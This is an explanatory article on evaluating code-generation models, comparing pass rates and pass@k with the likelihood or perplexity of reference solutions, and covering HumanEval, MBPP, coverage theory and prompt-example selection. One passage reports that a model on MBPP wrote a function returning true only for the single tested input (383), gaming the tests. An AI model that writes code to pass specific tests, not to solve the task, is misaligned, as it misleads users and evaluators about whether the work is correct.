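# Using the likelihood of a reference solution in place of pass rates when evaluating code generation

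## How generated code is scored, and why one problem says so little

Code generation is the task of writing a working program from a description of what it should do. Large language models write the program one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, or a run of symbols or spaces. Researchers usually judge a model by sampling programs from it and running them against tests. They can also take a program already known to be correct and compute how probable the model makes it, which requires no generated program. People care about test results because they want programs that work, but the probability takes less work to obtain and changes smoothly where test results jump, so researchers have used it as a surrogate, or stand-in, for test results.

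### What a benchmark problem contains

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public GitHub code. The prompt for each problem contains the first line of a function and a docstring, a plain-language description that often includes an example or two. In one of the easiest problems, the function must add 1 to every element of a list, and the docstring shows [1, 2, 3] becoming [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the rest of the function, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's hidden tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. Each problem also comes with a reference solution, which is a finished function body.

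Earlier evaluations compared generated programs with the reference solution directly, often using BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared word sequences. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs overlapped heavily. Their samples show why. Three of eight Codex attempts at a function that recognises prime numbers are correct, but they have little text in common. One tries every smaller number as a divisor, one tries only odd numbers up to the square root, and one steps through candidate divisors six at a time. Three of the wrong attempts use the same loop as a correct one and lack only a check that rejects the number 1.

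Google released MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Paid crowdworkers wrote its 974 short tasks, each with a description (typically one sentence), three tests and a reference solution that passes them. The reference solutions average 6.8 lines. The standard prompt includes all three tests, and a model can occasionally exploit this. When asked to recognise Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), with 383 as the only positive example, the largest model wrote a function that returned true only for 383. Such blatant cheating was rare. To see how often less obvious errors passed the tests, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of them under the ordinary tests and 29 under the harder ones, so roughly 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong.

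HumanEval has the same weakness, which Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) tried to fix in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* Their HumanEval+ keeps the 164 problems but raises the average number of tests to 764. To create the new tests, they had ChatGPT propose difficult inputs and then mutated those inputs automatically. Nearly every model's score fell, with GPT-4 dropping from 88.4% to 76.2%. Some rankings also changed, as two open models that had done no better than ChatGPT on the old tests beat it on the new ones.

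Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of the 164 original reference solutions (11%) were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. One date checker rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all 164 solutions. A bad reference solution matters little for ordinary scoring as long as the tests are right, but measuring the probability of the original solutions rewards models for predicting defective code on those 18 problems.

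### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate p of a model on a problem is the probability that one program sampled from the model passes all the tests. It depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. The most important setting is the temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most probable next token. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model in principle always writes the same program, so p is either 0 or 1.

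Programmers with tests to hand can try several programs and keep one that works. The measure pass@k reflects this: it is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes. On a single problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Codex with 12 billion parameters scored 28.8% on HumanEval at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100.

Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious way is to draw k programs and record whether any passes, but the result is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

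estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-program subsets of the n samples that contain no passing program. When fewer than k programs failed, no such subset exists and the estimate is 1.

Suppose 2 of 10 sampled programs pass and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs from the ten, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them include neither passing program, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

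This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Any five of the ten samples are independent draws from the model, so all five fail with probability (1 − p)^5. The fraction averages over all such groups of five, and an average of quantities with the same expected value has that expected value too. Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. If the true pass rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672, but this estimate averages about 0.59 with ten samples.

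The estimator is unbiased, but a single estimate can be far from the true value. With the same true rate of 0.2, ten samples contain no pass 11% of the time, one pass 27%, two passes 30% and three passes 20%. The corresponding estimates of pass@5 are 0, 0.5, 0.778 and 0.917. More samples reduce the error, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), which works out worst-case error margins for the estimator, recommends drawing at least two to four times as many programs as k. The samples must also be independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases for one program, because the formula then no longer estimates pass@k.

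### Where the coarseness comes from

Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex has pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If the model attempts each problem once, the most likely result, with a probability of about 74%, is that it passes the first and fails the other two. The second and third problems then both score 0, although the model is 34 times as likely to solve the second. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?*, propose perplexity as a finer measure for single problems because one attempt at one problem can only score 0 or 1.

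It is still common to score a model on one attempt per problem. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues did this in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which compared 27 prompt wordings on HumanEval+ with five models, giving 22,140 pass-or-fail results. They compare two wordings with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the outcomes differ. If two wordings give the same outcome on 150 of the 164 problems, the test uses only the other 14.

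Drawing a few samples instead of one helps less than one might hope. If two problems have pass rates of 2% and 8%, ten samples will all fail 82% of the time on the harder problem and 43% of the time on the easier one, so both often score zero despite the fourfold difference in pass rate. The table gives the chance that every sampled program fails.

| True pass rate | 1 sample | 10 samples | 200 samples |
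|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 83% | 16% | below 0.01% |
| 8% | 92% | 43% | below 0.01% |
| 2% | 98% | 82% | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

Textbook error bars are misleading here. The usual formula for the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, with the observed pass rate used for p. Zero passes in ten attempts therefore gives a standard error of exactly zero, which implies certainty, even though a pass rate as high as 26% would still produce ten straight failures one time in twenty. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that standard intervals are also miscalibrated for small benchmarks, and it joins them in recommending methods designed for small samples.

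Averaging over HumanEval's 164 problems removes much of the noise, but a single run can still be off by several problems. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports scores for four set-ups built from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, both from a single run and as the mean of five runs. The single-run scores were 5.0 to 7.8 problems higher than the means. One set-up solved 106 problems in the single run but averaged 98.2 over five. A developer could not have detected in a single run a change that shifted the score by three or four problems.

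Pass rates also lose information at both ends of the scale. In 2021, the general-purpose GPT models that Chen and colleagues tested solved close to 0% of HumanEval, and the smallest open model in their comparison, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, solved 0.75%. Two models with scores this low may differ greatly in how close they come to writing a correct program, but their scores will be nearly the same. Even a model with a much higher overall score can score at or near zero on many individual problems. Austin and colleagues drew 80 samples per MBPP problem from their largest model, which has 137 billion parameters. At least one sample passed on about 59% of problems, but under 17% of all samples passed, and many of the solved problems had only one or two passing samples.

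The strongest models now solve nearly every problem in HumanEval and MBPP. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) puts frontier models at or above 95% on both benchmarks and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets. Its figures for recent models are consensus estimates, because no single published number exists, but direct measurements roughly agree. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) used the stricter HumanEval+ tests on 24 HumanEval problems and found 6 wrong programs in 72 from GPT-5.3-codex and 2 in 72 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on HumanEvalFix, a variant in which the model repairs a broken function.

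Much smaller models score nearly as high. In *Beyond Pass@k* (not the paper of the same name above), Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on programming problems. It then scored 90.0% on MBPP with one sample per problem and 98.5% with ten.

Scores near 100% hide differences between models, just as scores near zero do. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) dropped 59 HumanEval problems as invalid or containing wrong examples, and gave several models ten attempts at each of the remaining 105. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini tied at 96.2%, or 101 problems each. On problems from the programming contest site CodeForces, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.0% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 38.9%.

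A single attempt either passes or fails, but the pass rate is a probability, and with enough samples anyone can measure it on one problem as precisely as they like. With 200 samples, the two problems at 2% and 8% would yield about 4 and 16 passes, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The obstacles are the compute that sampling takes and the floor, where the pass rate is so low that every sample may fail.

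Scoring code by running it takes a lot of computation. Drawing 200 samples for each of 164 problems produces 32,800 programs. Liu and colleagues did this at four temperatures for most of their 26 models, which makes 131,200 programs per model. Running each program on all 764 tests would take about 100 million test executions per model, although an evaluator can stop at a program's first failure. Unknown code also has to be run safely, and Chen and colleagues built an isolated environment to do this.

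As the pass rate p approaches zero, the number of samples needed to see a pass grows without limit. A researcher needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which is about 600 for a pass rate of 0.5% and three million for a pass rate of one in a million. Sampling until a program passes can still measure some of these small rates.

### Scoring a text without generating it

At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. To generate text, it picks one of those tokens, appends it and repeats. To score a reference solution, the researcher instead feeds in the prompt followed by the solution and records the probability the model gave to each token of the solution. Because all the tokens are known in advance and the calculation at each position uses only the earlier ones, a transformer (the type of network behind these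 models) can process every position in a single pass.

Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole solution. The product is usually tiny, so people work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is a sum over tokens. For a prompt x and a solution y made of tokens y1, y2 and so on up to yT,

log P(y | x) = log P(y1 | x) + log P(y2 | x, y1) + … + log P(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

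Training also uses the log-likelihood of reference solutions. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex on solved problems to raise this quantity, leaving the prompt tokens out of the sum.

Longer programs nearly always have lower log-likelihoods, simply because they have more tokens to multiply. Perplexity corrects for this. Xu and colleagues define it as

perplexity = P(y | x)^(−1/T)

which is the inverse of the typical (geometric mean) probability per token. It is never below 1, and lower values mean a more probable text. Imagine a solution of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25. Their product is 0.09, and the perplexity is 0.09^(−1/4), or about 1.83. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to an average uncertainty of one coin toss per token.

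Per-token scores are hard to compare between models because models divide text into tokens differently. Chen and colleagues gave Codex extra tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%. Suppose two models give a program the same probability, 2^(−100), but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 70. The first model has a perplexity of 2 and the second has a perplexity of 2.69.

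Bits per byte (BPB) avoids this by dividing by the length of the text itself:

BPB = −log2 P(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

BPB counts bytes in UTF-8, the standard text encoding, which uses one byte for each ordinary letter, digit or space. If the program above is 300 bytes long, both models score 100/300, or 0.33 bits per byte. For one model and one text, BPB and perplexity carry the same information, because BPB equals tokens per byte times the base-2 logarithm of perplexity. Of the two, only BPB can be compared directly between models with different token sets.

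Both measures can still change when the pass rate is stuck at zero. A model that gives a 50-token reference solution a probability of 10^(−30) has a perplexity of 3.98. If further training raises the probability to 10^(−20), the perplexity drops to 2.51. The researcher can see this change clearly even if all the programs sampled before and after the training fail.

Scoring the reference solutions of HumanEval takes 164 passes through the model, one per problem, while a careful estimate of the pass rates takes 32,800 generated programs. If those programs are about as long as the reference solutions, the model processes around 200 times as many program tokens when generating them. Generation is also slower per token, because the model must produce each token before it can start the next. Scoring needs no isolated environment or tests, and it has no sampling noise because it gives the same number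 every time, apart from small rounding effects. The score still depends on which problems are chosen and on the one reference solution used for each.

The method requires whoever runs the model to return its probabilities for text that the user supplies, but the model's weights can stay private. Xu and colleagues call this a gray-box requirement.

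## One small problem worked by hand: how the two measures are related

Given a prompt, a language model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the texts it could write. The pass rate is the share of that probability on correct programs, and the likelihood of the reference solution is the share on one of those programs. How well one measure tracks the other therefore depends on how much probability the model gives to the other correct programs.

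### Pass rate times reference share

The HumanEval problem of adding 1 to every element of a list is small enough to work through in full. Suppose the reference solution is a list comprehension, a one-line Python form that builds a new list from an old one. A loop also solves the problem, and so does Python's map function, which applies an operation to each element:

```
return [i + 1 for i in l]

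result = []
for i in l:
    result.append(i + 1)
return result

return list(map(lambda i: i + 1, l))
```

Chen and colleagues print the list comprehension as Codex's passing answer to this problem. A model could just as well name the variable x, write 1 + i, or add a comment. The number of such variants is unlimited, and each is a different text with its own probability.

Write r for the reference solution, x for the prompt and p for the pass rate. The reference share s is the fraction of the probability on all correct programs that falls on the reference, so s = P(r | x) / p. Rearranging gives

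P(r | x) = p × s

This is exact as long as the reference passes the tests. But the pass rate has to describe programs sampled from the same probabilities that scored the reference, which means temperature 1 with no tokens cut off. Published pass rates often use other settings. For Codex, Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, and found that a temperature of 0.2 gave one of their models its best pass@1. At that temperature, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.60 and the only alternative 0.40 picks the first token 88% of the time. The score also has to include the marker that ends the program. Without it, P(r | x) is the probability of every text that starts with the reference, including texts where later code breaks the program.

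Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(r | x) = log p + log s

A change in the log-likelihood therefore equals the change in the log pass rate only if the share stays fixed. If a new prompt doubles the probability of the reference, the pass rate doubles when the share stays the same, but does not change when the share also doubles.

Since the share is at most 1, the pass rate is at least P(r | x). A model that gives the reference a probability of 0.30 must solve the problem at least 30% of the time. P(r | x) sets no upper limit on the pass rate, because a model can give the reference almost no probability and still solve the problem every time.

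### How the better likelihood can go with the worse pass rate

Consider two models whose probabilities for the list problem are as follows, with a reference solution of 12 tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of other correct programs | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability of wrong programs | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Pass rate | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Reference share | 0.75 | 0.11 |
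| Reference-solution perplexity | 1.11 | 1.21 |

A has lower perplexity on the reference solution, but B solves the problem more than twice as often. B writes the function in several ways, usually different from the reference. A nearly always writes the list comprehension when it gets the problem right, but it usually gets the problem wrong.

Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, used the term "program aliasing" for the existence of many correct programs for one specification. They worked with Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves an agent around a grid and places markers. Their models were given five pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. In one example, a program that repeats three instructions four times has the same effect as one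 that repeats them until it reaches a marker. Training on reference programs penalises a model for writing the second program if the dataset contains the first.

Bunel and colleagues first trained models to predict the references, then used reinforcement learning to reward any program that handled all five pairs and a sixth, hidden one. The table gives the percentage of test problems on which the model's top-ranked program was correct, and the percentage on which it matched the reference exactly. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

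| Training method | Training examples | Correct | Exact match | Matches among correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 1 million | 71.9% | 39.9% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 million | 75.7% | 8.2% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding variety and speed | 1 million | 77.1% | 32.2% | 42% |
| References only | 10,000 | 12.6% | 8.9% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 25.3% | 17.6% | 70% |

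The last column resembles the reference share, but it considers only the top-ranked program for each problem, not all of the model's probabilities. With 10,000 examples it barely moved, as exact matches doubled along with correct programs. With a million examples it fell sharply, as exact matches dropped while correctness improved. After plain reinforcement learning, many of the top programs differed from the reference only in steps that cancel out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn, which prevent an exact match but don't affect correctness.

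Style alone can change the share. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately uses this effect to choose training answers that suit a model. Its method shows the model an answer the model itself wrote to a different question, then scores a candidate answer. A fluent answer in an unfamiliar style should then get a higher perplexity. This sensitivity to style is useful for picking training data, but it is a source of error when evaluating correctness.

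Adding more reference solutions helps in small cases. Suppose model B's 0.80 consists of 0.45 on the loop, 0.20 on the map call and 0.15 on everything else, while model A's 0.10 consists of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Adding the probabilities of the original reference, the loop and the map call gives 0.38 for A and 0.75 for B, which ranks the models correctly. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, recommends at least three reference solutions per problem and programming language, and advises against computing closeness to a reference with fewer. Its measures compare generated code with the references, but it needs several references for the same reason.

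Three references cover only a small fraction of the correct ways to write a longer program. A 60-token program with ten places where either of two variable names or phrasings would work equally well has 1,024 correct versions, all using the same algorithm. Two models that always write one of these versions both have a pass rate of 1. If one model picks the reference's option 90% of the time at each place, the reference has a probability of 0.35 and a perplexity of 1.02. If the other picks it half the time, the probability is about 0.001 and the perplexity is 1.12, a difference that comes entirely from the share.

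### Why likelihood is most useful near a pass rate of zero

Suppose a model's pass rate on the list problem rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 during training, and its reference share stays at 0.2. Two hundred samples would probably all fail at either rate. But the probability of the reference rises from 2 in 10 million to 2 in 100,000, the same hundredfold increase as the pass rate. The perplexity over 12 tokens falls from 3.62 to 2.46.

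The share does not need to be constant here for the likelihood to show that the pass rate rose. If the share halved or doubled during training, the hundredfold rise in the likelihood would correspond to a 200-fold or 50-fold rise in the pass rate. When the pass rate is already high, however, even a small change in the share can move the likelihood in the opposite direction from the pass rate. If a model improves from a pass rate of 0.90 to 0.95 while its share falls from 0.50 to 0.47, the probability of the reference falls from 0.450 to 0.447.

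Nobody can check the share when no sampled program passes. A researcher who infers an improvement in the pass rate from the likelihood alone therefore assumes that the share changed by less than the likelihood did. This is plausible for two nearby checkpoints of one training run, but less plausible for models trained on different code or with different methods.

### What dividing by length does

A long program can be very improbable even when its perplexity is close to 1. A perplexity of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 11% over 12 tokens, but only about 0.002% over 60 tokens.

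| Perplexity | Probability of a 12-token program | Of a 60-token program | Of a 200-token program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 79% | 30% | 1.9% |
| 1.05 | 56% | 5.4% | 0.006% |
| 1.20 | 11% | 0.002% | about 10^(−16) |

A model that gives the 60-token program a probability of 2 in 100,000 could have a pass rate of 90%, if the program is one of many correct ones it can write, or of 2 in 100,000, if it is the only one. So perplexity can rank two models on one program, but it does not estimate how often either one passes.

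For a fixed program and tokenization, dividing by length does not change the ranking of models, because every model's log-likelihood is divided by the same number. Dividing by length can, however, change which of two problems looks easier. A 60-token reference with a perplexity of 1.1 looks easier than a 12-token reference with a perplexity of 1.2, but the model gives the longer one a probability of 0.3% and the shorter one 11%. Long programs contain a lot of predictable text, such as closing brackets and repeated names, which lowers their perplexity.

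### One decisive token

The average can also hide a single bad prediction. A 60-token program might work only if one comparison is "less than" rather than "less than or equal to". Model C gives that token a probability of 0.01 and every other token 0.99. Model D gives all 60 tokens a probability of 0.90. C has a perplexity of 1.09 and D has 1.11, so C looks better, although it gets the comparison wrong 99% of the time.

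Multiplying the token probabilities without dividing by length still ranks C above D, since C gives the whole reference a probability of 0.55% and D gives it 0.18%. Suppose the other 59 tokens are matters of style, so departing from the reference there never breaks the program. Then the pass rate is the probability of the decisive token, and the other 59 tokens determine the share. By the identity, C's 0.55% is a pass rate of 0.01 times a share of 0.55, while D's 0.18% is a pass rate of 0.90 times a share of 0.002. If every departure from the reference broke the program, the share would be 1 for both models and C would be the better one. Real programs fall between these two cases, and the likelihood alone does not show where.

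One remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports a finding by Fang and colleagues that about 9% of the tokens in natural text are "key". Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with performance on tasks, while perplexity on the rest had almost none. Fang and colleagues developed their measure, LongPPL, for long documents. It predicted less well than ordinary perplexity in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which tested how well each measure predicts the success of different styles of written reasoning for a 4-billion-parameter model. Two versions of LongPPL reached rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The texts were short, which may explain the difference.

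A researcher can also test which tokens cause a difference in perplexity. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of texts that differ in only a few pivotal tokens, and calculates how much of the perplexity difference comes from those tokens. For code, the natural pair would be a correct program and a copy with one bug.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that the averaging problem is unavoidable in one simple setting, copying a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose a model can copy every initial stretch of some endless string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently long stretch, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, with a log-perplexity at most slightly above −log(1 − γ). As the model's confidence in the first string approaches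 certainty, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied string approaches zero.

Flipping one bit of the original produces such a string. In a long input, one changed bit has almost no effect on the model's predictions, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That mistake lowers the total log-likelihood by a limited amount, so its effect on the average shrinks as the string gets longer. The proof assumes greedy decoding, a lower limit on the probabilities the model can output, and a decoder-only transformer (the usual design for language models) whose position encoding meets a technical condition, as most current methods do. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer trained on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The theorem shows that such strings exist but not that they are common, and it concerns long strings,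 while most benchmark programs are short.

### Likelihood and the quality of samples

Researchers who build image generators met the same problem earlier. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, considered a model that uses a good image generator 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. If g(x) is the probability density that the good generator gives an image and b(x) is the one from the noise, then

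log[0.01 g(x) + 0.99 b(x)] ≥ log g(x) − log 100

Nearly all of its images are worthless, but its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), below that of the good generator. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so nobody would notice this gap. The argument depends on the data having many dimensions, because the gap is at most 4.61 nats however large the image is.

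The same construction works for code. Suppose a model writes gibberish 99% of the time and otherwise writes like a good programmer. Its pass rate is a hundredth of the programmer's. Gibberish is never correct, so the reference's share of the pass rate doesn't change, and the probability of the reference also falls by a factor of 100. The total log-likelihood reflects the full drop, but dividing by length makes it hard to see. Perplexity rises by 47% for a 12-token program, 8% for a 60-token program and 0.5% for a 1,000-token program.

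Theis and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a lookup table of training images with a little noise added produces convincing pictures but gives new images a very low likelihood. Similarly, a code model that had memorised one correct program for each problem, always different from the reference, would have a pass rate of 1 and an infinite perplexity on the reference solutions.

Both cases are artificial, and they prove only that likelihood and sample quality can diverge. Theis and colleagues mention one experiment in which image models with higher likelihoods also produced samples that were better at fooling human observers. They point out that those models all had the same training objective and produced only small patches, and that the correlation might disappear for a different set of models. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025)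 finds that more recent image generators with better log-likelihoods often score slightly worse on a standard measure of realism.

### Averaging over problems, and the theory of coverage

The comparisons so far have each concerned one problem, but a benchmark score averages over many. The pass rate averages probabilities, while the log-likelihood averages their logarithms, so a probability near zero lowers the average log-likelihood sharply. The two averages can therefore disagree even when every problem has only one correct program and the share is always 1.

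Suppose model A gives the correct program a probability of 0.99 on 80% of problems and 0.01 on the other 20%, while model B gives it 0.60 on 60% of problems and 0.40 on the rest. Model A has the higher average pass rate, 0.79 against 0.52. But model B has the better average negative log-likelihood, 0.67 nats against 0.93, where lower is better. With ten samples per problem, model B also has the higher pass rate, with a pass@10 of 0.998 against 0.82.

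Veličković and colleagues analyse this trade-off for yes-or-no questions, assuming a model that is equally confident in every answer. They show that a more confident model's perplexity improves only if its accuracy also rises enough. To measure how often this matters, they compared log-perplexity with accuracy across 50 checkpoints of a model learning to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On strings as short as those in training, the correlation was −0.94, close to ideal. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest training length, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities.

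Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask which property of a model determines its success when it can make N attempts and keep the best. With tests as the judge, this success rate is pass@N. Their answer is the coverage profile. Take a source of good solutions, which gives a solution y the probability π(y | x), and a model that gives it P(y | x). Then

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / P(y | x) ≥ N

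for a random problem and a solution drawn from the source. Despite the name, lower is better, because Cov_N measures how often the model makes a good solution at least N times less likely than the source does.

When each problem has one fixed reference, the source gives that reference a probability of 1, so Cov_N is the fraction of problems on which the model gives the reference a probability of 1/N or less. Anyone who has the reference likelihoods can compute it by counting instead of averaging.

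*The Coverage Principle* proves that good coverage is enough for success. If Cov_M is at most one half, then drawing 2M log(1/ε) programs per problem brings the success rate to within Cov_M + ε of the source's. For example, suppose the reference has a probability above 1% on 90% of problems. Then M is 100 and Cov_M is at most 0.10. With ε = 0.01, about 920 samples per problem are enough to solve at least 89% of problems on average. The paper also proves that good coverage is necessary, but in a weaker sense. For any model and any N, there is a task on which N attempts fall short of the source by at least half of Cov_2N. The task used in the proof accepts only the poorly covered solutions. Ordinary tests accept any correct program, so a model can solve many problems whose references it covers poorly.

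Average log-loss gives only a loose limit on coverage. With one fixed reference r per problem x, the average log-loss L is the average of −log P(r | x). By the theorem, Cov_N is at most L / log(N/e), where e is about 2.718. If the references are 60 tokens long and each has a perplexity of 1.2, L is 10.9 nats. The limit is then above 1, and so uninformative, until N passes about 150,000. The paper shows that no better general limit of this kind exists, because this one is nearly exact for some models.

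Log-loss is an average, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. If one kind of solution makes up 1% of the source and never appears in the training examples, a model may give it a probability of zero. The model's log-loss is then infinite, although it fails to cover only 1% of the source's solutions. Length also raises log-loss. In one experiment, small transformers learned to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and a small part of the training data was too hard for them. The gap between their log-loss and the lowest possible value grew in proportion to the path length, while coverage stayed the same.

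A second experiment shows log-loss improving while pass@N gets worse. Each graph had four valid paths, only one of which appeared in the training data. An odd-or-even rule determined that path in 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule did in the other 10%. The model could not distinguish the two kinds of graph. The loss kept falling throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then got worse as the model became less likely to follow the rarer rule. Loss and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

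A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model follows the common rule with probability q and the opposite rule otherwise. The table compares an even split (q = 0.5) with the q that minimises the loss.

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-loss (nats) | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| pass@1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| pass@2 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| pass@5 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A model with one or two attempts should try the common rule more often, but a model with five does better if it splits its attempts evenly. Log-loss does not depend on the number of attempts, so it cannot give the right model the better score in both cases.

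Coverage usually can't be computed, because nobody knows the source's probabilities when the source is something like all human-written code. *The Coverage Principle* therefore proposes a tournament between candidate models. For each model and each rival, the researcher counts the held-out solutions to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the model does. The winner is the model whose highest count against any rival is the lowest. Like perplexity, the tournament needs only the likelihoods of existing solutions. In the graph experiment, it picked checkpoints with a better pass@N than selecting by lowest loss did.

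These results assume that the source produces correct solutions reasonably often and that the training and test problems come from the same distribution. The paper's main theorem, that ordinary next-token training leads to good coverage, also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters could reproduce the source exactly. The coverage profile compares probabilities text by text, which the paper calls conservative. For example, if the source always solves the list problem with a comprehension and a model always solves it correctly with a loop, the model counts as failing to cover that problem.

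## Choosing examples for a prompt: the proposal to use perplexity on single problems

A programmer who asks a model for a function can include examples of what the function should return, and some examples help more than others. In a December 2024 study, Xu and colleagues tried to pick the most helpful ones automatically. They ranked examples by how probable each one made the reference solution, because a single pass or fail result can't show small differences in how much each example helped.

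### The task and the two selection methods

The prompts in HumanEval+ combine a description with a few input-output examples, such as `incr_list([1,2,3]) == [2,3,4]`. Xu and colleagues assume that a larger pool of such examples is available from documentation or existing tests. Including the whole pool would be slow, as Meta's code model CodeLlama took about twice as long with ten examples as with none. The task is to rank the pool so that the top few examples give the highest pass@1.

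Write u for the description, e for an example and y for the reference solution, which has T tokens. The first of two perplexities in the study is the reference-solution perplexity when the prompt contains that example:

target perplexity of e = P(y | u, e)^(−1/T)

The other is the perplexity of the prompt itself, where S is the number of tokens in the description and example together:

source perplexity of e = P(u, e)^(−1/S)

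A high source perplexity means that the model assigns low probability to the example. Only the source perplexity can be computed without a reference solution, which a programmer who wants new code does not have.

The simpler selection method, CodeExemplar-Free, picks the examples with the highest source perplexity, on the assumption that every example helps by making the description less ambiguous and that examples the model could not have written itself help most.

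The other method, CodeExemplar-Base, learns from target perplexities measured on training problems. CodeLlama reads a description with one example, and the researchers record its internal state at the 16th layer. A small four-layer network then learns to predict the target perplexity from that state. On a new problem, the network can rank the examples without the reference solution.

Both methods score each example separately and take the top N, so the two highest-scoring examples might clarify the same point.

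Xu and colleagues took the pool from HumanEval+'s own tests and kept some tests back for scoring. They describe the splits inconsistently. They give the split of problems as 80:20 into training and test sets in one place, and as 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets in another. Either way, 20% of the 164 problems, or about 33, are left for testing. They give the split of tests as 60:20:20 in the main text but 80:20 in the appendix.

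### How much one example changes the perplexity

The study measured the target perplexity of every single example with five models. The table gives averages over problems. Each model uses its own tokenizer, so the numbers are best compared within a row.

| Model | Parameters | No example | Best example | Average example | Median example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 662 million | 1.38 million | 309 million | 277 million |
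| T5-base | 220 million | 4.09 million | 1.62 million | 4.34 million | 3.72 million |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 4.73 | 2.31 | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Llama | 8 billion | 3.20 | 2.15 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 3.21 | 1.76 | 3.35 | 3.15 |

The two T5 models are older general-purpose text models. Their perplexities are far higher than the roughly 32,000 that would result from guessing evenly among T5's roughly 32,000 tokens, so they are of little use for judging code prompts.

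For CodeLlama, the best example lowers the perplexity from 3.21 to 1.76, but the average example raises it to 3.35. Xu and colleagues conclude that most examples help, because the median example lowers it to 3.15. That drop of 0.06 is smaller than either figure's standard error (0.11 and 0.12), although the error on the difference may be smaller because both figures cover the same problems. The average is higher than the median, which suggests that a few examples raise the perplexity considerably.

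Finding the best example in this sense requires the reference solution, so 1.76 is a limit on what choosing a single example could achieve. Neither selection method is guaranteed to reach it.

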